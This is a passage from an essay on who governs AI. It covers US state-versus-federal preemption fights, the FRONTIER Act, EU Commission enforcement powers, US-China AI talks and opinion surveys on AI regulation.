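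Industry's main objection to state AI laws is that they conflict. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, gives the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He thinks such conflicts cost small firms the most. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

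Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states are "laboratories of democracy". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government and keep fraud and children's safety with the states. He opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because three years "is a lifetime in AI". Hayek's case for learning by trial and error supports Fiefia's position, while the liberal preference for uniform, predictable law supports Schruers's.

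One clause of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would affect how much control states keep over AI developers. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its first version barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed a *floor* instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. If the federal rule gave developers 30 days to report an incident and one state gave them 15, the first version would void the state's deadline. A floor would preserve it, and a developer might then report everything within 15 days rather than run two systems. That state's voters would then have set the practice for people in the other 49, who cannot vote there. A uniform federal deadline would avoid this, but a mistake in it would also apply everywhere.

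The presidency has tried to narrow the states' role without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The White House can also influence state legislation without such authority. Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia then defeated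 a sitting senator in a primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

Another objection applies to both state and federal bills. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that many proposals treat AI as a static technology and urges legislators to spare small firms. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations does spare small firms, but it will become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. It also limits the law to so few companies that a general rule can begin to resemble a command to those companies.

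### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce its rules on *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

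The European Commission's role comes closer to central control than the US state laws do, since the Commission interprets the rules, investigates companies and sets the fines. If it misjudges a technology, the mistake affects all 27 member countries. Defenders can answer that the American industry wants a single rulebook from Congress too. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or reduce the Commission's fines, and the elected European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so. Companies can limit the Commission's power by refusing to sell in Europe, but Europeans then lose access to their products.

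### Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue", but both promised to exchange views on risks and open a channel for reporting incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release.

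Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

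So far the two governments have no new power over anyone, and a channel for incident reports requires no common aim beyond avoiding a disaster. But their language should worry a liberal. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain "under human control". Bessent wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Neither said which humans should be in control or who could remove them, so Society A's committee of nine would fit both statements. Citizens of either country have little say in the talks, though Americans can vote out the officials who conduct them. The best reply to this worry is that preventing a weakest-link harm requires the cooperation of whoever could cause it, whether or not they govern by consent.

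### What people say they want

Surveys show broad support for more regulation, but few cover who should hold the power. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% chose not far enough and 21% too far. In the same survey, 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Some people must therefore want both stronger government regulation and more personal control, which general rules could offer but a central controller could not.

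In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 Americans to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development. The question did not specify which institution would make the rules, and it presented slower development as their only downside.

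People are more divided over whom to trust. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the public's best interests. University researchers ranked first, with 50% of respondents having a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them, followed by the military at 49%. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted particular governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These answers are more consistent with a preference for several authorities close to home than for one world authority, but respondents rated each body separately and did not have to choose between them.

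### What present ownership cannot tell

Most available figures measure who owns or sells AI, but the collective capacity to steer it depends on whether other people can change what the owners do. A supplier with 40% of the market whose customers could leave within a week has less power over them than one with 10% whose customers no longer know how to work without its product. Neither market shares nor surveys of people who have never tried to switch measure this difference.

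The American elections of November 2026 offer some evidence of collective steering. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan presented her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act 16 days after the vote. Her changes may have had other causes, but voters could clearly still replace the people who write AI law. It is less clear whether those lawmakers could make a company withdraw a model that hospitals and tax offices rely on, and requiring companies to publish safety plans does not test this.

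All these observations also come from years when companies and governments still need people, so we cannot use them to test Duvenaud's forecast. A better test would follow many cities or countries as AI takes over more of their administration, and record after each change of government how many of the new leaders' decisions the administrative systems carried out.
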